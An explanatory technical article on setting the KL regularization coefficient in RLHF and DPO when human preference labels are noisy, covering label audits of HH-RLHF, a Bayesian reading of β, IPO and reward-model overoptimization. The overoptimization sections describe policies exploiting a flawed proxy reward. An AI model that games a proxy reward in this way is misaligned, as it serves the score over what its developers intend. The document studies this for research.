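# Setting regularization strength in preference optimization when the reliability of human feedback is unknown

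## What the coefficient does and how human feedback can be unreliable

Preference optimization trains a language model on human comparisons. People pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes answers like the chosen ones more probable. This stage usually follows pretraining on a large body of text and fine-tuning on example answers. Developers use it for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which people can recognize more easily than they can write down as a formula.

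The people who compare a model's answers get tired, guess, disagree with each other and are fooled in the same ways, so developers usually limit how far these comparisons can change the model. They add a penalty that grows as the trained model moves away from the original. The KL coefficient, written β, sets the weight of that penalty. The less reliable the feedback is, the higher β should be, but developers usually don't know how reliable their feedback is.

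### The penalized objective

A policy, in this literature, is a rule that gives each possible response y to a prompt x a probability. The model before preference training is the reference policy, π_ref. Given a reward r(x, y) that scores responses, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is β times the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over those same responses. The divergence is measured in nats and is zero when the two policies are identical. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to those the reward was learned on.

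The best policy under this objective has a known form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, put to new use. Each response's probability is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Three responses are enough to show the effect:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Probability at β = 1 | Probability at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
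| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.27 |

At β = 4 the model still answers A most often. At β = 1 the ranking reverses and C becomes the most common answer. Average reward rises from 0.70 under the reference policy to 0.86 at β = 4 and 1.35 at β = 1. The KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.02 nats at β = 4 and 0.32 nats at β = 1.

Only the ratio r/β enters the formula, so doubling both the rewards and β changes nothing. A coefficient that works in one project is therefore a poor guide for another whose rewards have a different scale. Small changes in β can also have large effects. When Stiennon and colleagues lowered β from 0.10 to 0.07 to 0.05 in three runs against the same reward model, the KL divergence rose from 3.8 to 9.4 to 19.0 nats.

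The rewards have to be inferred from the comparisons, usually with the Bradley–Terry model. Under this model, a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). A reward gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

Developers can use these comparisons to train a model in two ways. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI first fitted a separate reward model to the comparisons and then ran reinforcement learning against its scores, with the β penalty included. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that separating these steps helps in practice because developers can evaluate the reward model on its own.

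Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula for the best policy around, so that the reward equals β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss in the policy alone:

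L = −E[ log σ( β · log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) ) ]

Here y_w is the response the person chose, y_l is the one they rejected, and the average E runs over the recorded comparisons. The quantity β · log(π/π_ref) is the implicit reward. The loss has no separate KL term; *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the constraint enters through the reference policy. For C to beat A by a reward gap of 2 in the table above, their log-ratios must differ by 2 when β = 1 but only by 0.5 when β = 4. So β sets how far the probabilities must move to produce a given reward gap. If the annotator recorded the choice the wrong way round, y_w and y_l swap places and the loss moves the probabilities in the wrong direction.

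### Four kinds of unreliability

Random mistakes are the simplest case. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports one in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of conversations with a chosen and a rejected reply. A user said board games were a great idea for a date and asked for other suggestions. The chosen reply offered more board games, and the rejected one offered dancing, hiking and cooking together. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) models random mistakes by reversing each true preference with a fixed probability, the flip rate ε. When ε is below one half, the flips weaken the measured preference but don't reverse it. If one label in six is reversed, a response that should win 88% of the time wins about 75%, and the fitted reward gap shrinks from 2 to about 1.1.

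Close calls look similar in the data but have a different cause. In one HH-RLHF pair, a user wants help with an outdoor running routine; one reply asks what kind of running, and the other asks what kind of program. Neither choice is a mistake. The Bradley–Terry model already predicts a near-even split when the reward gap is small. Im and Li treat close calls separately from flips by dividing the reward gap by a number ω that grows with the annotators' uncertainty. Close calls also lower agreement between annotators. Two people whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly will agree only 61% of the time on a pair with a reward gap of 1.

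Annotators also differ in competence. Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement of about 65% for their least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons and about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. A single flip rate for a whole dataset averages over these differences, which matters more when a few annotators produce most of the data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that early in the collection of HH-RLHF, roughly 20 crowdworkers accounted for about 80% of the data. Excluding weaker annotators doesn't necessarily help. When Stiennon and colleagues left out the workers with poorer agreement rates, their reward model did not improve.

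Errors that annotators share are the most dangerous, because extra labels average out independent mistakes but leave shared ones in place and make them look like consensus. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, often preferred replies containing broken web links, even though they had been told that lying isn't helpful. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two more biases of this kind, a preference for longer answers and a preference for fluent but wrong ones.

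Suppose response C in the table got its reward of 2 because of its length and dead links. That 2 is its proxy reward, the score learned from feedback. Suppose also that its gold reward, meaning its true quality, is −1, and that the other two scores are accurate. The average gold reward is then 0.10 under the reference policy, 0.05 at β = 4 and −0.24 at β = 1. Lowering β from 4 to 1 therefore makes the model worse even though it raises the average proxy reward.

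Whether a preference for longer text counts as an error depends on what the developer wants. Stiennon and colleagues make this point about summaries, where a longer text covers more and a shorter one is faster to read. When they controlled for length, the preference for their models' summaries over human-written ones dropped by about 5 percentage points, to about 65% for the larger model, so length explained part of the models' advantage but not most of it.

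Genuine disagreement fits none of these categories. In one HH-RLHF example, a user asks for more things to do in San Diego. One reply suggests Legoland and the zoo, and the other suggests shopping and craft beer. A parent and a beer enthusiast could choose differently and both report their preferences correctly. There is no single true preference for either label to reverse, so the flip rate has no meaning for that pair. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) make the general point in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that diverse preferences cast doubt on whether the reward has a ground truth. Raising β gives everyone something closer to the reference policy, but it does not resolve the disagreement. That takes a model that asks who is travelling, or an explicit decision about whose taste prevails.

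This complication is not rare. Among the pairs on which their annotators agreed least, Yeh and colleagues attributed 28% of cases to subjective questions, 29% to different criteria, 37% to different thresholds for the same criterion, and 2% to mislabelling. The sample was small, but the ordering is hard to reconcile with treating all disagreement as noise.

Some labels may not express a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often construct an answer only because someone asked. In two datasets, they found that inconsistency was skewed in particular directions, and that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Skewed inconsistency behaves more like an error annotators share than like random label flips.

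### Measured agreement

Most of what developers know about the reliability of human feedback comes from having two people judge the same comparison. Agreement was low in the first large efforts. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) asked people to pick the best of four texts, a task on which guessing would give 25% agreement. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, and with their hired labelers on only 38% of sentiment comparisons and 46% of summary comparisons. Later projects used pairs, for which guessing gives 50%, and most trained their labelers more closely.

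| Source | Who judged the same comparisons | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two labelers, training data | 72% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labeler and researcher | 77% ± 2 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two researchers | 73% ± 4 |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Two training labelers | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Two labelers who produced no training data | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
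| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Crowdworker and researcher | About 63% |

These figures are not quite comparable. Stiennon and colleagues excluded comparisons on which either person was indifferent, which removes close calls and raises agreement. Anthropic selected the workers whose labels produced the 63% figure for the quality of their writing and never filtered them by agreement.

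Two further results from the summarization project suggest how much of the disagreement can be fixed. Taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, as expected if some of the disagreement came from independent errors. Researchers who discussed the comparisons with each other reached about 95% agreement. Discussion may have helped them find the right answer, or they may only have persuaded each other.

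### Audits of HH-RLHF

An agreement rate does not show which labels are wrong. Finding them requires re-examining the data, which outsiders have done only recently. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), a study of HH-RLHF, describes itself as the first external audit of a preference dataset. The claim that more than 25% of HH-RLHF's labels are noise has since been widely repeated. Im and Li repeat it and cite two sources, but both sources give about 25%, not more, and they measured different things.

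Yeh and colleagues had three members of their laboratory relabel 160 pairs, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as extra options. By majority vote, the three preferred the originally rejected response in 25% of pairs and called both responses bad in another 25%. This is direct human evidence, but the sample is small, and sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 18% to 32% around the 25% estimate. The three also agreed only moderately (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so some of their preferences for rejected responses must reflect their own mistakes and tastes.

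The other source, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), involved no human check. Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on the dataset and found that the average score favored the rejected response, giving a negative margin, for about 25% of pairs. They then had GPT-4 relabel a validation set. Its labels matched the originals on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest positive margins, 54.4% of pairs with margins near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest margins. The 25% therefore includes both pairs with strongly negative margins, whose labels another judge would mostly reverse, and pairs just below zero, which are close calls.

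If nearly all of those pairs carried reversed labels, flipping them back should work at least as well as deleting them, but the evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues got a better reward model by flipping the lowest-scoring groups. *RLTHF* (2025) reports gains from flipping 25% of HH-RLHF, but then uses the flipped labels as ground truth for all its experiments, which assumes that the flips were correct. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025), a benchmark of 13 cleaning methods, reports that flipping the pairs flagged by this reward-gap method lowered the trained model's average gold reward from 6.00 to 5.25, whereas deleting them raised it to 6.33.

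Newer audits give figures both above and below 25%. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge randomly chosen pairs, each shown beside a similar pair that seemed to contradict it. Gemini judged 14.9% of the training pairs and 18.4% of the test pairs faulty. The count fell sharply when several models had to agree. Among the test pairs they examined, Gemini alone confirmed 191 errors, but the count was 118 when two of three different models had to agree and 38 when all three did. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that Cleanlab, a statistical tool for finding suspect labels, flagged 38.97% of samples.

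For *Wait, that's not an option* (2024), three annotators checked 50 examples from a filtered part of HH-RLHF and found that over 40% of the chosen answers were incorrect. This figure is higher still, but it is not a flip rate, because an incorrect answer can still be the better of the two. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) offers indirect evidence. When the researchers deliberately reversed labels, the predictions of reward models trained on HH-RLHF moved towards 50/50 faster than those of models trained on most other datasets. The researchers suggest that HH-RLHF already contained more noise, but they also found that it has many more pairs of similar responses than UltraFeedback, and such pairs could produce the same effect.

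A second careful judge would probably reverse about 15% to 25% of HH-RLHF's labels. The share could be above 25%, but neither cited source found one that high. These estimates don't include errors that both judges make.

### The practical problem

A developer has to choose β before or during training, usually with less information than HH-RLHF's auditors had. Trying several values and asking the same labelers which model they like best is not a safe way to choose. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* calls that kind of evaluation perilous because it shows that the policy satisfies those labelers, but not whether their judgments capture what the developers care about.

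In a hypothetical example, a team has 50,000 comparisons, each labelled by one person, and 2,000 more that two people labelled independently. Those two agree 73% of the time, much like the labelers in the table above. The team has no verified labels, so it cannot check whether anyone's choice was right.

The agreement rate is well measured, with a standard error of about one percentage point over 2,000 pairs. But the team doesn't know what caused the 540 disagreements. They could be slips by two competent annotators, the work of one good annotator and one careless one, or reasonable disagreements over responses of nearly equal quality. Each explanation would justify a different degree of trust in the other 50,000 labels. The 1,460 agreements can't be assumed correct either, because they include any errors that both annotators made.

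## Reading the coefficient as the strength of a prior

The penalized objective has the same form as a standard Bayesian method for combining a prior belief with evidence of doubtful quality. The reference policy is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence, and 1/β sets how much that evidence counts. This reading leads to a simple rule for unreliable rewards, which is to divide the coefficient suited to a perfectly accurate reward by the reward's reliability. The rule depends on strong assumptions. Noisy labels also make a trained model more cautious without any change to β, so a developer who applies the rule carelessly can correct for the same noise twice.

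### From the objective to a posterior

Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the best policy with a few lines of calculus. For a single prompt, the task is to find probabilities π(y) that sum to 1 and maximize

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Adding a little probability to response y changes this total at the rate r(y) − β · [log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1]. At the maximum the rate must be the same for every response. Otherwise, moving probability from a response with a low rate to one with a high rate would still raise the total. Setting the rate equal to a constant c and solving for π(y) gives

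π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) · exp(−(c + β)/β)

The last factor is the same for every response, so all it does is make the probabilities sum to 1. Writing it as 1/Z gives the formula behind the three-response table:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective is strictly concave, so its maximum is unique. Fan's proof assumes that β is positive, that rewards have an upper bound, and that the reference policy gives some probability to every response the trained policy can produce. A response with zero probability under the reference policy therefore stays at zero however high its reward, just as a hypothesis with zero prior probability stays at zero whatever the evidence.

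Under Bayes' rule, a posterior is proportional to a prior times a likelihood. A generalized posterior raises the likelihood to a power w. When w is 1 this is the ordinary rule, when w is ½ each piece of evidence counts half, and when w is 0 the evidence has no effect. If exp(r) is the likelihood, exp(r/β) is that likelihood raised to the power w = 1/β. In the three-response example, the odds of C to A under the reference policy are 0.4 to 1. The reward gap of 2 multiplies those odds by e² = 7.4 at β = 1, but only by e^0.5 = 1.6 at β = 4.

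Korbak and colleagues show that the objective equals β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Z doesn't depend on π, the policy being trained, so maximizing the objective brings π as close as possible to the posterior π*. Statisticians call this variational inference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) samples approximately from π* instead of training a policy to match it. The method draws many attempts at a task from a fixed language model, then drops or duplicates them according to their estimated rewards. On shopping, science and crafting tasks, it outperformed prompting alone and, with enough computation, a reinforcement learning method that needs access to the model's weights.

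In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) describe the KL penalty as controlling the strength of the update. With no penalty, the update is infinite and the reward is treated as "absolute truth". They note that developers often limit the distance from the original model by stopping training early instead, and doubt that the formal result carries over to that case.

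Reading β as the strength of a prior doesn't determine which value is right. Korbak and colleagues concede that their perspective "currently offers limited guidance" on choosing hyperparameters. They add that it doesn't explain why average reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training.

One reason for the limited guidance is that exp(r) is usually not the probability of anything, which is why Fan calls it a pseudo-likelihood. For some tasks, Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking people how probable it is that an output has a certain property and using the logarithm of their answer as the reward. At β = 1, training then performs an ordinary Bayesian update on the output having that property. Bradley–Terry rewards allow a looser version of this, because the exponential of the reward gap between two responses is the odds that a person prefers one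 to the other. Setting β = 1 therefore multiplies the reference model's odds between the two responses by those preference odds. This may still be a poor choice, because the preference odds come from the same fallible labels.

### Uncertainty about the reward

The prior here is a distribution over responses, not a belief about which responses are good, and the update treats the reward as known. A developer who doubts the reward has to account for that doubt separately, and the obvious way to do so makes the model less cautious.

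Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single reward for each response with a distribution that has mean μ and variance σ². They then apply the Bayesian reading by averaging exp(r/β) over that distribution. When the distribution is normal, the result is the same as using the reward

μ + σ²/(2β)

Uncertainty raises the effective reward because the exponential gives more weight to the chance that a response is excellent than to the equal chance that it is poor. To make uncertainty lower the effective reward instead, Hahami and colleagues introduce an imaginary adversary who can worsen the reward distribution but incurs a penalty for each nat of change. The effective reward is then μ − σ²/(2β). They set the penalty per nat to β for simplicity and acknowledge that the two need not be equal.

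Suppose the developer is sure that response B has a reward of 1, while C has an average reward of 2 with a standard deviation of 1.5. At β = 1, the Bayesian average raises C's reward from 2 to 3.1, while the adversarial version lowers it to 0.9, just below B's.

A developer who wants to maximize expected gold reward minus the KL penalty should use neither correction, because that objective is linear in the reward and so depends only on the mean. All three approaches give the same policy when every response is equally uncertain, since adding the same amount to every reward does not change the policy. The choice therefore matters only if the developer can tell which rewards are more uncertain than others. A standard reward model does not provide that information because it outputs only a single score for each response.

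### Dividing by the reliability

The expected-reward approach gives a rule for β. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus an independent error with a mean of zero, and both follow normal distributions. A response with a very high proxy score probably got there partly through a lucky error, so its expected gold reward is closer to the average than its proxy score is. The size of this correction is ρ, the reliability:

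E[gold | proxy] = m + ρ · (proxy − m), where ρ = Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error))

and m is the average gold reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives this formula and uses it to explain why optimizing a noisy proxy improves the gold reward by less than the proxy predicts.

The rest is a short derivation. Let β₀ be the base coefficient, the one the developer would want if the reward were perfectly accurate. The developer wants to maximize the expected gold reward minus β₀ times the KL divergence. Apart from a constant, that is

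ρ · E[proxy] − β₀ · KL = ρ · ( E[proxy] − (β₀/ρ) · KL )

The factor ρ outside the brackets doesn't affect which policy is best, so the developer should train on the proxy with β = β₀/ρ. With ρ = 0.5, the coefficient doubles.

In the three-response example, a base coefficient of 1 and a reliability of 0.5 give β = 2. The probabilities of A, B and C become 32.5%, 32.2% and 35.3%, and the KL divergence drops from 0.32 nats to 0.08. Doubling β cuts the divergence to about a quarter, which is typical for small movements, where the divergence is roughly proportional to 1/β².

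The derivation depends on all of the following:

1. One extra unit of gold reward adds one unit to the proxy on average. A heavily regularized reward model may already have pulled its scores towards the average, and dividing by ρ would then correct them a second time.
2. The error is unrelated to the gold reward.
3. Both are normally distributed across the responses to a prompt. With other distributions, the expected gold reward may not rise in a straight line with the proxy.
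4. The reliability is the same for all prompts and all kinds of response. Only differences between responses to the same prompt affect the policy, so ρ has to describe those differences. A reward model that mainly distinguishes easy prompts from hard ones can look reliable across a whole dataset and still have a low ρ in this sense.
5. Training favours responses only because of their proxy scores. If it finds a whole family of bad responses that the reward model overrates, then high scores no longer carry the gold reward that the formula predicts.
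6. The developer knows ρ and β₀. Estimating ρ from the labels is a problem in its own right, and β₀ isn't a property of the labels at all.

If β₀ is zero, β₀/ρ is also zero, however bad the labels are. Multiplying every reward by 0.5 doesn't change their order, so a developer with no other reason to stay near the reference policy should still always choose the response with the highest proxy score. That response is worth less than it appears, but under these assumptions no other is better. Unreliability of this kind therefore strengthens an existing reason to stay near the reference policy but doesn't create one. Korbak and colleagues offer a possible reason when they argue that, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, nobody would want a language model that only ever produced the single best text.

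The rule also can't explain overoptimization. As *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* points out, if independent error of this kind were the only problem, gold reward would always rise with proxy reward. In experiments, gold reward eventually falls, so at least one of the assumptions must fail in practice.

The assumption of normal errors matters because *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) concludes that a KL penalty does not mitigate errors with heavy tails, meaning errors whose extreme values are much more common than a normal distribution allows. For example, suppose that one response in a million has a proxy reward of 1,000 by mistake, while typical errors are around 1. A policy that produces this response 1% of the time raises the average proxy reward by 10 and the KL divergence by about 0.08 nats. The gain exceeds the KL penalty unless β is above about 120. With normal errors,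 a one-in-a-million response has an error of about 4.8, so the same change gains about 0.05, which is less than the penalty at β = 1. No estimate of ρ based on typical responses would distinguish these two cases.

### Noise that has already lowered the reward

The rule takes the proxy's scale as given, but inconsistent labels change that scale. Suppose annotators prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(κ · (r₁ − r₂)). The number κ measures their consistency: at κ = 0 they toss a coin, at κ = 1 they follow the Bradley–Terry model, and at very high values they nearly always pick the better response. (Im and Li's ω, which divides the reward gap, is 1/κ.)

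DPO models the same choice as σ(β · Δ), where Δ is the margin, the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. With unlimited data, the best fit makes the two probabilities equal, so β · Δ = κ · (r₁ − r₂) and

Δ = (κ/β) · (r₁ − r₂)

The trained model depends only on the ratio κ/β. Halving the annotators' consistency, κ, therefore has the same effect as doubling β, even though no one has changed the setting. The comparisons alone don't show how consistent the annotators are, because inconsistent annotators judging large differences in quality make the same choices as consistent annotators judging small ones.

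*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) states the relation in the other direction. In the notation used here, a developer who wants the policy that β₀ would give with the true rewards should set the DPO coefficient to κ · β₀. For this kind of noise, β should therefore be lower when annotators are less consistent, whereas the reliability rule sets it higher.

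The two results are compatible because they correct for different effects. Suppose the fitted reward equals κ times the gold reward plus an independent error. Each extra unit of proxy reward then predicts ρ/κ extra units of gold reward, and the derivation above gives

β = β₀ · κ/ρ

Inconsistent annotators can lower κ by pulling every measured preference towards 50/50, and can lower ρ by leaving random errors in the fitted rewards. If κ and ρ are both 0.5, the two corrections cancel and β should stay at β₀. With a very large number of labels, the random errors average out and only the correction for κ remains.

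Training with a separate reward model works the same way, because a Bradley–Terry reward model learns κ · r instead of r. Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier projects shifted their rewards to average zero, which leaves the shrinkage in place. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation would remove it, so two teams with the same labels and the same β could get different effective regularization if only one of them does this.

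Random flips also shrink the fitted reward gap, but not by a constant factor. The table shows how a flip rate of 0.2 changes the log-odds that DPO fits. For example, a true preference of 90% becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%.

| True preference | Observed preference | True log-odds | Observed log-odds | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 | 59% |
| 75% | 65% | 1.10 | 0.62 | 56% |
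| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 99% | 79.4% | 4.60 | 1.35 | 29% |

The observed log-odds cannot exceed 1.39, the value for an 80% preference. Flips therefore change the log-odds most for the clearest preferences, so no single β can reproduce or undo their effect on all pairs.

Suppose a team wants β₀ = 1 and has a pair with a true preference of 90%. With clean labels, the margin would be 2.20 nats. With 20% of the labels flipped and β still at 1, it is 1.05 nats, about what clean labels would give at β = 2.1. If the team doubles β because it has heard that its labels are noisy, it counts the same flips twice, and the margin drops to 0.52 nats, as if the labels were clean and β were 4.2.

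Errors that annotators share don't produce this automatic caution. If nearly everyone prefers the reply with the dead links, the measured preference for it is strong and the margin is large. The protection is therefore greatest against independent errors, which are less dangerous.

### One label per pair

The argument so far requires enough labels to measure each preference, but most datasets have only one label per pair. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the prior can then fail to constrain DPO at all.

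Consider a pair in which people prefer the first response 80% of the time. A single label gives an observed preference rate of either 100% or 0%, and even three labels have a 52% chance of all agreeing. When the labels are unanimous, the DPO loss for the pair is −log σ(β · Δ), which falls towards zero as the margin Δ grows. For every positive β, the loss is lowest at an infinite margin, where the rejected response has a probability of zero. A larger β makes the loss fall faster but doesn't move this optimum.

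The team with 50,000 single labels and 2,000 double labels has unanimous labels for 99% of its pairs, counting the 50,000 labeled once and the 1,460 on which both annotators agreed. Only the other 540 pairs have a finite best margin, which is zero. If the model could fit each pair separately, raising β from 0.1 to 10 would not change the optimum for any pair.

A real model can't fit each pair separately, since the same weights produce all its responses, and similar pairs with opposite labels push those weights in opposite directions. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping can also limit the problem. They argue that a separate reward model offers more protection, because in practice it never reaches the infinite reward gaps needed to fit unanimous labels exactly, and this underfitting keeps the final policy near the reference. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through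 Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) repeats that DPO, which lacks this protection, can produce policies that always give the same answer.

The remedy that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose is identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the log-odds of a preference with the preference probability itself. A probability can't exceed 1, so the target margin stays finite. For each labelled pair the loss is

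(Δ − 1/(2β))²

Under IPO, the best margin for a unanimous label is 0.5 nats at β = 1 and 0.125 nats at β = 4, so the coefficient again limits the margin. Random flips also have a simpler effect than under DPO. IPO's best margin is proportional to the average label (counting +1 for one response and −1 for the other), and flips at rate ε multiply that average by 1 − 2ε for every pair. A flip rate of 0.2 therefore has the same effect as dividing β by 0.6, whatever the true preference. A developer who knew ε could reverse this exactly, which isn't possible with DPO. The IPO paper tests the method only on small illustrative problems, not on language models.

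Training never reaches an infinite margin, so β still has an effect on DPO models in practice. But the effect comes partly from how fast the model learns. The gradient of the loss with respect to the margin has size β · σ(−β · Δ), which equals β/2 at the start of training. A very small β therefore means very small steps. Kruzhilov models training as stopping once the gradient falls below some threshold t, which gives a final margin of

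Δ = (1/β) · log(β/t − 1)

when β is above 2t, and no movement at all when it is below. The margin is largest when β is about 4.6 times the threshold, and it shrinks on either side.

Kruzhilov tested this by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. The model ended 0.54 nats per token from the reference policy at β = 0.01 and 0.83 nats at β = 0.002. At still lower values it hardly moved, although under the Bayesian reading those values should have meant almost complete trust in the labels. AdamW, which adjusts its own step sizes, partly hides the effect, but Kruzhilov found it there too at very small β. A developer who compares values of β at one learning rate is therefore also changing how fast the model learns.

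### Evidence from best-of-N sampling

Experiments with a method that involves no training give some support to the central prediction that a less reliable proxy calls for a stronger pull towards the reference policy. In best-of-N sampling, a model generates N responses and a reward model selects the one with the highest score. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) adds a bonus for similarity to the other N − 1 responses. The bonus favours typical responses over outliers, and its weight has a role similar to that of β.

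They used one public reward model as the proxy and others as the gold reward, with 128 responses to each of 805 prompts. With a reward model called SHP-Large as the proxy, the best weight depended on which model played the gold role:

| Gold reward model | Rank correlation with SHP-Large | Best weight on similarity |
|---|---|---|
| SHP-XL | 0.66 | Close to 0 |
| OASST | 0.29 | 0.1 to 1.0 |
| PairRM | 0.20 | 0.1 to 1.0 |

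Jinnai and colleagues conclude that the correlation between the proxy and gold rewards "seems to be the key factor". They computed it among responses to the same prompt, as the reliability rule requires. In another experiment, regularization helped most when the proxy agreed less with the gold reward, and made little difference when they had trained the proxy on plenty of noise-free labels.

The results support the rule's prediction that a less reliable proxy needs a larger weight, but they can't confirm its exact form. If the proxy were gold plus independent error, ρ would be the square of the ordinary correlation. Squaring the rank correlations instead gives rough reliabilities of 0.44 for SHP-XL, 0.08 for OASST and 0.04 for PairRM. β₀/ρ would then predict weights for OASST and PairRM about five and eleven times as high as for SHP-XL, but a best weight close to zero is too imprecise to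 check those ratios. The similarity bonus is also not a KL penalty, and when Jinnai and colleagues tried a KL version, it barely improved on ordinary best-of-N.

Other results in the same paper show that the best weight depends on more than how well the proxy reward correlates with the gold reward. With the Eurus model as the gold reward, the best weight on one set of prompts was 0.5 for SHP-Large and 20 for OASST, even though OASST had the higher correlation with Eurus (0.40 against 0.32). The two reward models may score on different scales, and 20 was the highest weight the search allowed. But the proxy's scale can't explain why the best weight for SHP-Large alone ranged from 0.05 on helpfulness prompts to 2.0 on harmlessness prompts. Jinnai and colleagues found that as few as ten prompts were enough to choose a nearly optimal weight, provided the responses had gold scores.

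## What overoptimization experiments show about the KL penalty

When a model trains for long enough against a learned proxy reward, its gold reward usually rises and then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. The reliability rule, β₀/ρ, doesn't predict that fall. In the main study of overoptimization, the KL penalty preserved gold reward no better than stopping training early.

### How gold reward changes with distance

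Measuring this effect with human judges would take a very large number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the source of the gold reward. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model, held back 10% for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-N sampling, and scored the results with the gold model.

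The gold model always marked the higher-scoring response as the winner, so every label was correct. Gold reward still fell once optimization went far enough. Overoptimization therefore doesn't require label errors, because a proxy trained on correctly labeled comparisons can still score responses inaccurately when they differ from its training data.

In one example from the study, a small proxy chose among answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

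| Responses sampled | Response with the highest proxy reward | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Single questions are erratic, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, the gain in gold reward is

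best-of-N: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The positive numbers a and b depend on the method and the proxy. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000 responses, about 10 nats. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives the KL divergence at which gold reward peaks:

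best-of-N: (a / 2b)²

reinforcement learning: exp(2a/b − 2)

The second peak is very sensitive to the ratio a/b. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, it lies at 20 nats. Lowering a/b by 10% would move it to 12 nats, and raising a/b by 10% would move it to 33. But the curve is flat near the top, so a developer who stopped at 12 or 33 nats when the true peak was at 20 would lose less than 4% of the possible gain.

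When the error is large, overshooting the best KL divergence loses more of the gain than undershooting it by the same factor. Under the reinforcement learning formula, stopping at a quarter of the best KL divergence loses 15% of the peak gain, whereas going to four times it loses 39%. For best-of-N, the losses are 25% and 100%. These percentages are the same for any a and b, so a developer who doesn't know where the peak is should prefer too much regularization to too little.

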